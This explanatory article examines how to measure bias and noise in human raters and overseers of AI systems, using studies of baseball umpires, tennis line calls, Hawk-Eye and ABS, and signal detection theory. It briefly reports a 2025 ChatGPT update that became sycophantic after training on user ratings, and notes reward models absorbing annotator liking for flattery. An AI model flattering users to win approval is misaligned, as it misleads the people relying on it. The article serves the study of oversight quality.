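# Measuring bias and error in human raters of AI against ground truth: what studies of sports officials teach

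## Why measure human raters against a known answer?

Companies that build AI systems depend on people to tell good outputs from bad ones. Some compare a chatbot's answers, and the company trains the chatbot on their choices. Others approve or block the actions an AI system proposes as it works. The word "rater" covers both groups and anyone else whose judgment is recorded and used. Developers rarely know how often their raters are right, because most of the questions they give raters have no known answer.

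Baseball umpires and tennis line judges are also raters, but their calls can be checked because cameras have recorded where the ball went for roughly two decades. Economists have used those records to test whether officials show racial bias, favour the home side or tire as a game goes on. Such tests need a reference answer, meaning one against which a rater's judgment is scored. What AI developers can borrow from the sports research depends largely on where they could get such an answer.

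### How human judgments shape an AI model

The main route is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people are predicted to prefer. Developers start with a language model that can already answer questions. The part that involves raters then has three steps.

First, the model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and an annotator, a person paid to label or compare AI outputs, marks which is better. The form often offers a scale running from "A is much better" to "B is much better" (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which ruled out ties, and then kept only which response the annotator preferred, not how strongly. A record that an annotator judged one of two responses better than the other is called a preference label.

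Second, developers fit a reward model to the labels, so that it can score responses no person has seen. The standard method is the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a gap between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a gap of one point gives about 73%. Developers adjust the reward model until these probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The formula doesn't distinguish good reasons for preferring A from bad ones. If annotators pick the longer of two equally good responses 55% of the time, the best-fitting model scores the longer one about 0.2 points higher.

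Third, the language model generates many new responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm shifts the language model toward responses that score well. A penalty usually keeps it from moving too far from its starting point. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), companies rarely run this process only once. They keep updating the preference data and the reward models, so a persistent bias among annotators has many chances to reach the product.

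Human raters now provide only some of the labels. Lambert says a human label costs a dollar or more, while one from an AI model costs less than a cent, and describes research in which an AI judge handles most comparisons and people handle the hard ones.

An overseer approves, rejects or corrects what an AI system does or proposes, for instance when a coding agent asks permission to delete a set of files. The overseer usually judges a single proposal, with no second version to compare it with, and the decision takes effect at once. An annotator's choice is one label among thousands and only slightly affects a later model. An overseer can err in two ways, by allowing something harmful or by stopping something harmless, and in that respect is closer to an umpire than an annotator is.

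### What umpires, line judges and referees decide

In baseball, when a pitcher throws to a batter who does not swing, the umpire behind home plate must call the pitch a strike or a ball. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let the batter advance to first base, called a walk. Baseball Savant's *ABS Metrics Documentation* calls a ball or strike without a swing a "called pitch", and nearly all the research on umpires concerns these pitches.

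The rule for a strike is geometric. A pitch is a strike if any part of the ball passes through the strike zone, the space above home plate from the hollow below the batter's knee up to the midpoint between the shoulders and the top of the trousers. A typical game of about three hours has around 120 ball-or-strike calls, according to Archsmith, Heyes and colleagues (2021) in *The Dynamics of Inattention in the (Baseball) Field*. Their data cover more than 3 million of these calls, made by 127 umpires between 2008 and 2018.

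Line calls in tennis are easier to score than foul calls in football and basketball, because a line call is only about whether the ball landed in or out, while no device measures whether contact between players was a foul. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) studied tennis matches in which up to nine line umpires each watched particular lines, and a chair umpire ran the match and could overrule them.

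Baseball began tracking pitches with cameras in 2001, when the league tried a system called QuesTec in a few ballparks over the umpires' objections (Mills, 2017, *Umpire Analytics*). The physicist Adair (2003), in *Cameras and Computers, or Umpires?*, reconstructed how it worked. Two cameras high in the stands photographed the ball thirty times a second. A computer combined the two views to locate the ball about every four feet, then extended its path to the plate, where the batter blocked the view.

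By 2008 every major-league baseball park had tracking equipment, and anyone with some programming skill could download the location of each pitch together with the umpire's call. The parks now have twelve Hawk-Eye cameras each, and across the league they tracked more than 725,000 pitches in 2023, according to the league's page *Statcast*. Top-level men's tennis began using Hawk-Eye in March 2006, with six to ten cameras around the court. The company reports an average error of 3.6 millimetres, for a ball 67 millimetres wide. These instruments have limits, but they are far more precise than a person judging a fast ball by eye.

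### Error, bias and noise

An error is a judgment that departs from a valid reference answer. Mills scored just over 365,000 called pitches from the 2015 season and found that umpires got 89.9% of them right. They correctly called 87.8% of the true strikes and 90.7% of the true balls. In AI work, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined ratings of chatbot replies on a scale up to 100. One annotator gave 47 to a reply that repeated the user's prompt word for word. The reply deserved about 1, the score the same annotator gave it on another occasion.

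Bias is error that leans in a predictable direction, for instance toward one group, side or style. Mills studied pitches from 2008 to 2010 and found that, after allowing for location and many other factors, the odds of a strike call were about 7% higher for a home pitcher than for a visiting one. On a borderline pitch that would otherwise have an even chance of being called a strike, this raises the probability to just under 52%, a difference too small to notice on a single pitch. Lambert lists biases among annotators toward long responses, certain kinds of formatting, and responses that flatter the user or agree with what the user already believes.

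Noise is error with no consistent direction. Mills imagines an umpire whose strike zone is in exactly the right place but has fuzzy edges, so the same borderline pitch is a strike on one occasion and a ball on the next. Ghafouri and colleagues found a real example in an annotator who was shown the same exchange three times. The user typed "Hello" and the chatbot offered its help, and the annotator rated the exchange 10, 50 and 100 on the three occasions.

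*Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an extract from a book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, illustrates the difference between bias and noise with teams at a shooting range. One team's shots land systematically off target, while another's scatter widely around the bull's-eye. If someone removes the bull's-eye and leaves only the holes, the scatter is still visible, but nobody can tell whether the shots are off to one side. Similarly, a developer can detect noise in raters by asking the same question twice, but must know the correct answer to detect bias.

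### A reference answer for every case

Instrumented ground truth is a reference answer that comes from a measuring device or a mechanical test and does not depend on the rater. Its precision is useful, but for an audit it matters more that the answer exists for every case, including those where the rater's decision would otherwise have hidden it.

Almog and colleagues compare line calls in tennis with bail decisions. Researchers can see whether a released defendant came back to court, but they can't see whether a detained defendant would have. This problem, known as selective labels, also arises in lending and medical screening. A judge may also know something the researcher does not, so a decision that looks wrong to the researcher may have had a good reason behind it. A line umpire has very little private information that could justify calling an out ball in.

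Overseers of AI are in the same position as the judge. If an overseer lets an agent delete files and the deletion does damage, someone will probably notice the mistake. If the overseer refuses, no one finds out whether the deletion would have done damage. A company that counted mistakes from such outcomes would find bad approvals but hardly any needless refusals, and it might conclude that the overseer who refused most often was its best.

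Complaints are also a poor sample of an official's calls. In spring 2025, Major League Baseball tested the Automated Ball-Strike system (ABS), which lets players appeal an umpire's call to the cameras. The tracking failed in only four of 88,534 instances. According to the league's guide, *Everything you need to know about the new ABS Challenge System* (2026), players challenged 2.6% of called pitches and won 52.2% of those challenges. Anyone who knew umpires only through their challenged calls would think they were wrong more than half the time. In Mills's full count, which covered an earlier season with a slightly different strike zone, about one call in ten was wrong.

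Some AI tasks have results that can be checked, much as camera footage can be used to check a referee's call. A mathematics problem may have a known answer, and a program can be run against tests. Lambert gives the example of a request for a poem in which every sentence starts with the letter "g", which a few lines of code can check. But most of what annotators judge, such as whether advice is helpful or a reply too blunt, can't be checked this way, and raters who disagree about it may both have a valid reading.

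### Why agreement among raters is a poor substitute

Without a reference answer, developers usually give the same item to several people and treat the majority's answer as correct. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, developers currently train reward models on the majority label, and they drop items with a lot of disagreement or give them less weight.

Agreement measures consistency, and raters can be consistently wrong. Mills asks the reader to picture an umpire whose strike zone has sharp edges but sits six inches too far to one side. This umpire is consistent but gets many pitches wrong, and a whole crew with the same shifted zone would agree on every call.

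Adair analysed 83,891 calls from 2002, the first season of large-scale tracking, and found that the differences between the 79 umpires' scores were almost entirely due to chance. The umpires were about equally good relative to one another, but as a group they differed markedly from the computer in the same direction. Among the low pitches on which they clearly disagreed with the computer, the umpires called 2,007 balls that the computer scored as strikes, and only 18 strikes that it scored as balls. Adair did not conclude that the umpires were at fault, and suspected that their zone was the traditional one. Whichever zone is right, comparing umpires only with one another could not have revealed the difference.

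The rate at which two raters agree doesn't by itself show how accurate they are. If two raters work independently and are each right 75% of the time on questions with two possible answers, they will both be right or both be wrong, and so agree, 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time. Two independent raters who are each right only 25% of the time will also agree 62.5% of the time.

Voting has the same blind spot. If each of five independent raters is right with probability p, the chance that at least three of them are right is

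10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If five raters, judging independently, are each right 75% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time. This is why voting is a popular way to reduce noise. But suppose that on some items a shared bias, such as a liking for confident prose, lowers each rater's accuracy to 45%. The majority of five is then right only about 41% of the time, which is worse than a single rater, and with 101 raters the figure falls to about 16%. Numerical ratings behave similarly, since averaging reduces independent noise but not a shared bias.

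In practice, items that raters share a lean on are mixed with items they don't, and the overall figures can look reassuring. Suppose the lean affects one item in five. A single rater is then right 69% of the time and the majority of five about 80%, so voting appears to have worked. But the affected items account for 35% of the single rater's errors and 59% of the majority's. Voting has removed much of the random error, so most of the remaining wrong labels come from the shared lean, which is the kind of pattern a reward model can learn.

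How much this matters depends on how often raters share a bias. If their errors were mostly noise, voting would meet most of developers' needs. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias", but only in comparison with labels from AI models, and he warns in the same book that annotators' biases pass easily into the finished model. Ordinary users' biases may also pass into a model through their feedback. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an additional reward signal. The model became noticeably sycophantic, and OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal, along with other changes, may have contributed.

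What looks like random noise in ratings may be systematic. In a set of harm ratings called PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the annotators rated the same kinds of content about 13 points less harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent half did. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. The data set has no reference answers, so nobody can check whether the more consistent annotators were also more accurate.

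## How far can the reference answer itself be trusted?

A reference answer can be wrong, in which case a rater who disagrees with it is right. The reference answer has three parts. The measurement records what happened, such as where a tennis ball landed. The definition turns that record into a verdict, such as in or out. The tolerance is the margin around the boundary within which a scorer does not count a call as an error. Changing any of these can change a rater's score even if the rater's calls stay the same.

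### How precise are the cameras?

Almog and colleagues followed the men's tour in treating Hawk-Eye's readings as the truth, because its reported average error in tennis is only 3.6 mm. In *You cannot be serious!* (2008), the sociologists Collins and Evans argued that it also matters how often the system is off by much more than the average, and they could find no published figure for that. They calculated that if the errors had a normal distribution (a bell curve), the standard deviation would be about 4.5 mm. One reading in twenty would then be off by more than about 9 mm, and one in a hundred by more than 11.7 mm.

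According to Popular Science's *How Accurate Is Hawk-Eye, Tennis's Ball-Caller?*, Hawk-Eye's makers replied that the real errors follow a different pattern, but they did not publish their formulas. The exact figures therefore remain a guess, though any instrument's measurements vary somewhat.

The spread matters most for the closest calls. In the 2007 Wimbledon final, officials called a shot by Rafael Nadal out. Nadal challenged, and the call was overturned because Hawk-Eye measured the ball as 1 mm in. If Hawk-Eye's errors follow a bell curve and balls land about equally often on either side of the line's edge, a ball measured at 1 mm in has roughly a 41% chance of having landed out. At 10 mm in, the chance is about 1%. Collins and Evans also doubted that a line painted on grass, or the edge of a furry ball, has a position to the nearest millimetre.

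Television viewers see an animated ball that touches the line or misses it, with no indication of this uncertainty. Collins and Evans wanted broadcasters to add error bars or a confidence level. Baseball's replays also lack these. Wang, Kamino and colleagues (2026), in *Inside Baseball*, interviewed eleven fans about ABS, and one called it "99% accurate", citing the animation. The researchers found only two official comments on its precision. The later, from 2025, gave a median error of 0.17 inches and 99% confidence that a reading is within 0.48 inches. Early in the 2026 season, ABC7's *MLB 2026* (2026) counted a dozen challenges to pitches that fell within the stated margin of error.

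Random errors of this size do less harm in an audit of thousands of calls than in a single match, because they go in both directions. A consistent error does more harm. If the cameras in one ballpark read every pitch half an inch too low, correct strike calls at the bottom of the zone would count as mistakes, and every umpire who worked there would seem biased in the same direction.

Instruments can also fail outright. In 2025 Wimbledon replaced its line judges with Hawk-Eye, which used about twelve cameras around each court, each recording 340 frames a second, according to Ingenia's *Wimbledon's technology is on point* (2025). Fendrich (2025) reported in *Wimbledon blames human error for glaring mistake by electronic system* that someone accidentally switched the system off during a fourth-round match on Centre Court on 6 July, and that it stayed off for three points before anyone noticed.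 On the third, Sonay Kartal hit a ball that clearly landed long, but no call came. The correct call would have given Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova the game. Instead, the chair umpire had the point replayed, and Kartal won the game but lost the match.

The system calls only balls that land out, so silence normally means that a ball was in, but it can also mean that the system isn't working. Two officials should have warned the umpire, and neither did. The club has since removed the operators' ability to turn off the tracking by hand. An audit of AI raters could go wrong in the same way if its software recorded a test that never ran as having no failures.

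Sometimes the measurement is correct but the umpires are given the wrong result. In May 2026 the cameras measured a pitch to Tyler Soderstrom of the Athletics as 0.8 inches below the strike zone, yet the ABS controller told the umpires that the system had confirmed the strike, according to ESPN's *Athletics get wrong end of ABS gaffe against Yankees* (2026). The Associated Press reported that the usual replay never appeared on the stadium's video board. The Athletics discovered the mistake on a dugout tablet at the end of the inning.

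### Which strike zone?

Tennis lines are at least visible. The strike zone is not, and baseball has had several versions of it.

| | Rulebook | Umpires before 2026 | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Three-dimensional box over home plate | No fixed edge; a curveball that only clipped the box was usually a ball | Flat rectangle, 17 inches wide, at the middle of the plate |
| Top | Midpoint between the shoulders and the top of the trousers, in the batter's stance | Varied between umpires and games | 53.5% of standing height |
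| Bottom | Just below the kneecap, in the batter's stance | Varied between umpires and games | 27% of standing height |

For a batter six feet tall, the ABS zone is a rectangle halfway back over the plate, from 19.4 to 38.5 inches above the ground. A curveball drops steeply as it crosses the 17-inch depth of the plate, so it can clip the front of the rulebook box and then pass under the ABS rectangle. Even with perfect measurement, that pitch is a strike by the rulebook and a ball under ABS.

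Wang and colleagues traced how the league arrived at its rectangle over seven years of trials. The league started in 2019 with a three-dimensional zone, as the rulebook requires. Players complained about the curveballs, so the league switched to a flat zone and moved it back from the front of the plate to the middle. It chose that position partly by asking umpires which pitches they would never call strikes.

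The rulebook ties the height of the strike zone to the batter's stance. The league tried that in 2023 but had trouble getting reliable data, partly because the system had no measurement point between the hip and the shoulder, so it went back to using standing height. It then had to choose the zone's limits as percentages of that height, and tried tops between 51% and 56%. The league wanted fewer strikeouts and walks, because fans like to see the ball in play, but as the zone shrank and strikeouts fell, walks rose. The final zone is slightly smaller than the one umpires had been calling, and it reduced strikeouts a little in testing.

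The strike zone is based on the batter's height, so its accuracy also depends on how accurately height is measured. A one-inch error in height moves the top of the zone by more than half an inch, which is more than the cameras' error on 99% of pitches. *Looking ahead to MLB's new Ball-Strike Challenge System* (2026) reports that one independent party therefore measures the players and another verifies the results. Newsday adds that players are measured between 10 a.m. and noon because people get slightly shorter during the day.

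Wang and colleagues conclude that the true strike zone was always in dispute, and that it makes more sense to treat ABS as the rule than as an approximation of it. Collins and Evans went further in 2008, arguing that sports should program such devices to reproduce officials' systematic errors and remove only the random ones, so that the games would change as little as possible. The league did something close to this with curveballs.

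That may be good for a sport, but it is a problem for an audit, because an auditor can't use a reference answer adjusted to fit raters' habits to test whether those habits are a bias. If a developer rewrites the labelling instructions until they match what annotators already do, the error rate will fall, but the developer will learn little about whether the annotators were right.

A change in how the reference answer is defined can also look like a change in the raters. The public baseball data gave each pitch's location at the front of the plate until 2025, and have given it at the middle since 2026. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, studied more than 4.1 million called pitches from 2015 to 2026. To avoid mistaking the new recording method for a change in umpiring, they recalculated where every older pitch crossed the middle of the plate and measured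 all twelve seasons against one fixed zone.

### How close is too close to count?

The website UmpScorecards, which grades major-league umpires, used to penalise only near-certain errors. It dropped this allowance in 2026 because ABS overturns calls with no apparent margin. According to UmpScorecards' *Automated Balls and Strikes* (2026), removing the allowance adds about 1.5 wrong calls per 100, and grading older calls on the ABS zone adds about another 0.5. The site had put umpires' accuracy at around 94%, so the two changes raise measured errors from about six per 100 to about eight, an increase of a third, for the same calls. The league also narrowed the buffer it used to grade umpires in 2025, according to FanGraphs' *Your Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update*.

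Measuring instruments are also allowed some error. The International Tennis Federation told Collins and Evans that a line-calling system could pass its tests despite wrong verdicts on balls within 5 mm of the line's outer edge, as long as no measurement was off by more than 10 mm. A system could therefore pass even if it placed a ball 2 mm in when it had landed 4 mm out. A full evaluation normally used 100 to 120 bounces, and only about a tenth of them landed that close to the line.

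It makes sense to base the tolerance on the instrument's precision. With ABS, a scorer might leave out any pitch within half an inch of the edge. Marking those close calls correct instead would inflate the rater's accuracy. Both methods make bias harder to detect, because it shows up mostly in close calls. The lean toward home pitchers that Mills measured would be hard to find in a data set without the borderline pitches.

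### What can serve as a reference answer for AI?

Developers have roughly four kinds of reference answer for AI outputs. From most to least trustworthy, they are a mechanical test, a deliberately planted error, expert judgment and another model's evaluation. They are ranked by how little they rely on anyone's opinion of the particular case. This ranking is only a rule of thumb, since a careful expert is more trustworthy than a sloppy test.

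A computer-checked proof is the most reliable mechanical test. The prover writes the argument in a formal language, and a program verifies every step. The remaining risk is that the formal statement may not match what the person who posed the problem had in mind, which the program can't verify.

Unit tests, which run a piece of code and compare its output with the expected output, are less reliable. Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an AI system must fix a real software problem. OpenAI released it in August 2024 after software developers had screened the tasks, partly because the tests in the original set often rejected correct solutions. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it no longer used the set. It had audited 27.6% of the tasks, chosen because models often failed them, and at least 59.4% of those still had tests that rejected correct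 solutions. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that a sample chosen this way can't give a rate for the whole benchmark. It does give a minimum of about 16% of all the tasks (59.4% of 27.6%).

Tests also accept wrong code. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an analysis of 251 patches, or proposed fixes, from one AI system, in which 12.75% were incorrect but passed. It also cites a study of three systems in which an average of 7.8% of the patches that passed were wrong. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *SWEPatchTest* that a test suite can correctly fail the faulty program and pass the official fix, but still give the wrong result for other fixes.

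Stricter tests help but can introduce their own errors. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a method that finds missing tests by using "mutants", plausible but deliberately wrong patches that pass the existing tests. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, or about 20%. Before that count, the team found that 53 of the 500 tasks had new tests tied to details of the official fix, and revised or removed those tests. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, the 20% figure still depends on the revised tests being right.

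Reference answers can be trusted more for some kinds of task. For *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), programmers with more than five years of Python experience checked 100 patches that had passed the tests, and the researchers judged from the results that the tests were reliable. They suspect that tests work better for debugging because the program is nearly correct at the start, which leaves less room for error.

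Faulty tests are especially unfair to careful human reviewers. When a bad patch passes its tests, a reviewer who rejects it loses a point and one who approves it gains a point.

An auditor can plant an error in an output believed to be correct and see whether the rater finds it. The auditor knows where that error is but may not know what else is wrong with the output, so a rater who flags a real mistake the auditor missed will seem to have raised a false alarm. The inserted change may also turn out to be harmless. And if planted errors are easier to spot than the ones models make, the test will overstate how many real errors raters catch.

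Expert judgment is the best reference available for many questions, such as whether medical advice is sound. But experts can misread a question, and they may share a mistaken belief with the raters they are checking, especially if both had the same training. They can also miss flaws they are looking for. Developers screened the tasks in SWE-bench Verified for flawed tests, and at least 16% of the tasks still had them.

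Another model's verdict is the cheapest reference answer to obtain and usually the least reliable. If the model learned from preference labels, it may have picked up annotators' liking for long or confident answers, so its agreement with annotators is weak evidence that they are right. It may also have the same blind spots as the model that produced the output.

### Correcting for a fallible reference

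Suppose a rater gives two-way verdicts, such as approve or reject, and is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The reference answer is wrong in a share *r*. Like two raters, the rater and the reference disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. If the two kinds of error are independent, the rate of disagreement *d* is

d = e(1 − r) + r(1 − e)

Take a rater who is wrong 2% of the time and a reference that is wrong 3% of the time. The disagreement is 0.02 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.98 = 0.0488, or about 4.9%. The rater appears more than twice as error-prone as they are, and 60% of the apparent errors are really errors in the reference. An auditor who knows *r* can solve for the rater's true error rate:

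e = (d − r) / (1 − 2r)

Here that gives 0.0188 / 0.94, which is 2%.

The result is sensitive to *r*, which the auditor has to estimate, usually by rechecking a sample of reference answers more carefully. If the auditor estimated that the reference was wrong 2% of the time, the formula would put the rater's error at 3%, but an estimate of 4% would bring it down to about 1%. Chance also adds uncertainty. With 1,000 cases, the 95% range for this rater's error is about 0.6% to 3.4%.

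Errors in the reference usually distort comparisons less than they distort single scores. If two raters judge similar cases against the same reference, and their errors are independent of its errors, a reference that is wrong 3% of the time shrinks the gap between their measured error rates by only 6%. For the same reason, a study that compares calls for home and visiting teams can tolerate a little random camera error.

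Independence often fails, even without a shared bias, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose the rater and the reference are both always right on nine cases in ten. On the remaining tenth, the rater is wrong 20% of the time and the reference 30%. The overall error rates are still 2% and 3%, but the two now disagree in only 3.8% of cases, and the formula gives a rater error of 0.9%, less than half the true figure. Applying the formula to the hard cases separately corrects this. The rater and the reference disagree on 38% of those cases, and (0.38 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.60) gives the correct 20%.

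Splitting the cases doesn't help if rater and reference make the same mistake for the same reason, as when annotators and a model judge both favour confident prose. Suppose the rater is wrong in 2% of cases and the reference in 3%, and they make the same mistake in 1%. Only the rater is wrong in another 1%, and only the reference in 2%, so they disagree in 3% of cases. The formula then puts the rater's error rate at (0.03 − 0.03) / 0.94, which is zero, when it is really 2%. If the reference shares all of the rater's errors, disagreement falls to 1% and the formula returns −2.1%. An auditor would see that a negative error rate is impossible, but could mistake a zero for a good result.

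If an auditor can't assume that the rater's errors are independent of the reference's, the rater's error rate can be anywhere from the difference between the disagreement rate *d* and the reference error rate *r* to their sum. With a disagreement rate of 4.9% and a reference error rate of 3%, the range is 1.9% to 7.9%. To narrow it, someone has to recheck some of the cases where the rater and reference agree, because a mistake they share doesn't show up as a disagreement.

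## How can a biased rater be told apart from an inaccurate one?

Even an accurate error rate doesn't show why a rater makes mistakes. One overseer might let harmful actions through because they can't recognise them, while another recognises them well but wants to be nearly certain before blocking anything. Training might help the first, but the second needs a different instruction. Signal detection theory separates these two problems. Engineers and psychologists developed it in the mid-twentieth century, partly for radar.

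### Sensitivity and threshold

Suppose raters check a chatbot's answers, half of them flawed and half sound, and flag the ones they think are flawed. Flagging a flawed answer is a hit, and flagging a sound one is a false alarm. The theory assumes that each answer gives the rater an impression of how bad it is, on a single scale. Impressions vary by chance, so those from sound answers form one bell curve, and those from flawed answers form another that is higher on the scale but overlaps the first. The rater flags every answer whose impression is above some cut-off.

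Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The threshold, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the curves up to the rater's cut-off. An auditor can calculate both from the rates of hits and false alarms:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84. If c is zero, the rater misses flawed answers at the same rate as they flag sound ones. A positive c means the rater wants more evidence before flagging.

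| Rater | Flawed answers flagged | Sound answers flagged | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 80% | 1.68 | 0 |
| B | 60% | 7.6% | 76% | 1.69 | 0.59 |
| C | 70% | 30% | 70% | 1.05 | 0 |

A and B tell flawed answers from sound ones equally well, even though B's accuracy falls between A's and C's. B is just more reluctant to flag, and could match A's results with a lower cut-off. C has the same cut-off as A and couldn't match A's results with any other. To catch 80% of the flawed answers, C would have to flag 42% of the sound ones.

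Accuracy also depends on the share of answers that are flawed. If only 5% were flawed, A would still be right 80% of the time, but B would be right 91% of the time, and a rater who never flagged anything would be right 95% of the time. Sensitivity and threshold don't change with the share of flawed answers, as long as the rater keeps the same cut-off.

These formulas assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. If some flaws are glaring and others subtle, the curve for flawed answers will be wider, and d′ will change somewhat even when a rater only moves the cut-off. The estimates also need a fair number of cases. With 100 flawed and 100 sound answers, the 95% range for sensitivity is about 1.3 to 2.1 for A and about 0.7 to 1.4 for C, so the ranges overlap. A rater with no false alarms would have an infinite d′, which auditors usually avoid by adding half a case to each count.

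### The umpire's curve

Hits and false alarms treat every flaw alike, however obvious it is. Baseball's cameras give more detail, because they record how far each pitch was from the edge of the strike zone. A researcher can plot the chance of a strike call against that distance, which gives an S-shaped curve. Lee and colleagues write it as

P(strike) = 1 / (1 + e^−((d + α) / σ))

Here *d* is the pitch's distance inside the edge in inches, negative for pitches outside. The umpire's own boundary, where the umpire is equally likely to call a strike or a ball, lies α inches outside the edge. σ sets the width of the uncertain region, with the chance of a strike call rising from 27% to 73% as a pitch moves from σ inches outside the umpire's boundary to σ inches inside it. So α measures the threshold, and a small σ makes the curve steep, which means high sensitivity.

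For the most common kind of fastball, σ averaged 1.00 inch between 2015 and 2025. An umpire with that σ, and a boundary exactly on the edge of the strike zone, would call a pitch one inch outside a strike 27% of the time. If the umpire's boundary were an inch too wide, he would call that pitch a strike 50% of the time. A machine has the steepest possible curve. *Who Gains When the Umpire Is a Machine?* (2026) reports that in Korea, where cameras have made every ball-strike call since 2024, the call depends only on the pitch's location and the batter's registered height.

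Auditors should fit a separate curve for each rater. Green and Daniels (2014), in *What Does it Take to Call a Strike?*, pooled more than a million calls by 75 umpires and found that the chance of a strike rose from 10% to 90% over a foot. With a σ of one inch, that rise would take only 4.4 inches. They noted that individual umpires' zones had sharper edges than the pooled zone, and that their smoothing method might also have blurred the edge. If each umpire draws a sharp line but in a different place, the pooled curve is shallow, and the differences between their thresholds can be mistaken for inaccuracy.

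How often a rater gives each verdict suggests where their threshold is but doesn't establish it. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Pitch Framing* (Deshpande and Wyner, 2017) reports that the umpire Angel Hernandez called 42.67% of pitches strikes and Mike DiMuro 39.92%, but Hernandez might have seen more pitches in the strike zone. The model therefore compared how the two would call pitches with the same pitcher, batter and catcher, and Hernandez still tended to have the larger zone.

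### More precise, but just as biased

In *The psychophysics of home plate umpire calls*, Flannagan, Mills and Goldstone (2024) fitted curves of this kind to 3,001,019 calls by 121 umpires from 2008 to 2015. They measured each pitch's distance from the centre of the strike zone and let the zone's size, position and shape vary between umpires, between home and visiting pitchers, and with the state of play. Umpires had a reason to improve during those years because their union's 2009 agreement with the league tied performance incentives to the camera measurements.

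The umpires' consistency, measured by the steepness of the curve, rose by roughly a third, and their strike zone moved closer to the rulebook's. The paper gives the narrowing of the zone as 1.2 inches in one place and 2.5 inches in another. Younger umpires learned faster. By the paper's estimate, ten years of training would raise consistency by 47% for a 30-year-old and by 25% for a 60-year-old who started at the same level.

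The bias toward home pitchers stayed about the same, with their zone about 0.2 inches larger than the visitors' at both the start and end of the period. If pitches are spread evenly around the edge, a shift of a given size changes the same number of calls whether the curve is steep or shallow. Home pitchers therefore kept getting about as many extra strikes, even as umpires made fewer random mistakes.

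Flannagan and his co-authors infer that the bias arises when umpires decide on a call, after they have seen the pitch. If the bias distorted what umpires saw, it would probably have faded as they saw more precisely. This evidence is indirect, because nobody recorded what the umpires perceived. The practical advice depends less on this inference. A league that wants to reduce a particular bias should reward umpires for reducing it, since rewards for overall accuracy may leave it unchanged.

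The results were more mixed for biases that depend on the count, the number of balls and strikes the batter already has. Some faded, and the bias on a full count (three balls and two strikes) had disappeared by 2015, but most persisted. Umpires might have a good reason to keep them.

### When a lean makes a rater more accurate

Green and Daniels call an umpire biased if the umpire's calls on pitches in the same place vary with something other than location. They found that every umpire was biased by that definition. Umpires called 58% of the pitches they would normally call strikes half the time as strikes when the count had three balls, one short of a walk, but only 31% when it had two strikes, one short of an out.

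Green and Daniels also expressed the bias as a threshold, which is how sure an umpire must be of a strike to call one. An unbiased umpire would need to be just over 50% sure. The average umpire needed to be 64% sure to call strike three, and even the least biased needed 55%. In their model, an umpire with a 64% threshold acts as though wrongly calling strike three were about 1.8 times as bad as wrongly calling a ball. The bias was stronger when umpires had to call immediately because a runner might be moving, so Green and Daniels thought it was intuitive rather than deliberate.

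One explanation was that umpires don't like to end a batter's turn themselves. In 2016 the pollster Guy Molyneux argued in Baseball Prospectus that they were trying to be right. With no balls and two strikes (0–2), pitchers usually throw outside the zone and batters swing at anything close, so only 9% of the pitches left for the umpire to call are true strikes. With three balls and no strikes (3–0), 58% are. An umpire who is unsure at 0–2 should therefore guess "ball".

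Molyneux's figures for 2010 to 2015 also give a sensitivity and a threshold for each count. In this table, a hit is a true strike that the umpire called a strike.

| Count | Share of true strikes | True strikes called strikes | True balls called strikes | d′ | c | Most accurate c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 58% | 93% | 23% | 2.2 | −0.37 | −0.15 |
| 0–0 | 44% | 87% | 15% | 2.2 | −0.04 | 0.11 |
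| 0–2 | 9% | 63% | 3% | 2.2 | 0.77 | 1.05 |

Sensitivity hardly changes, and nearly all the difference between counts is in the threshold. The last column gives the threshold that would produce the fewest errors, which for a share *s* of true strikes is

c = ln[(1 − s) / s] / d′

Umpires move their threshold in the right direction and by roughly the right amount, but they are a little too willing to call strikes in all three counts. The match is only approximate because the proportion of close pitches also differs between counts. Molyneux estimates that if umpires applied their first-pitch standards to every pitch, their accuracy would fall from 87.5% to 85.8%, which means about 6,000 more wrong calls a season.

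The rival explanations fit less well. The zone already shrinks at 0–1, when another strike wouldn't end the batter's turn, so a dislike of ending turns wouldn't by itself explain the change. The zone is also slightly smaller at 3–1 than on the first pitch. If umpires sympathised with whoever is losing the contest, as another theory held, they would enlarge the zone at 3–1 to help the pitcher, because the batter has a large advantage.

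Green and Daniels later changed their conclusion. On his website, Green sums up their 2014 paper as "Umpires are biased" and its successor, *Bayesian Instinct*, as "Umpires are not biased—they're Bayesian". A Bayesian reasoner combines new evidence with what they already had reason to expect. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Green added that a batter's decision not to swing at a close pitch at 0–2 is evidence that the pitch was a ball. But he still said this made umpires more biased as well as more accurate, and compared them with employers who judge applicants by traits they aren't supposed to consider.

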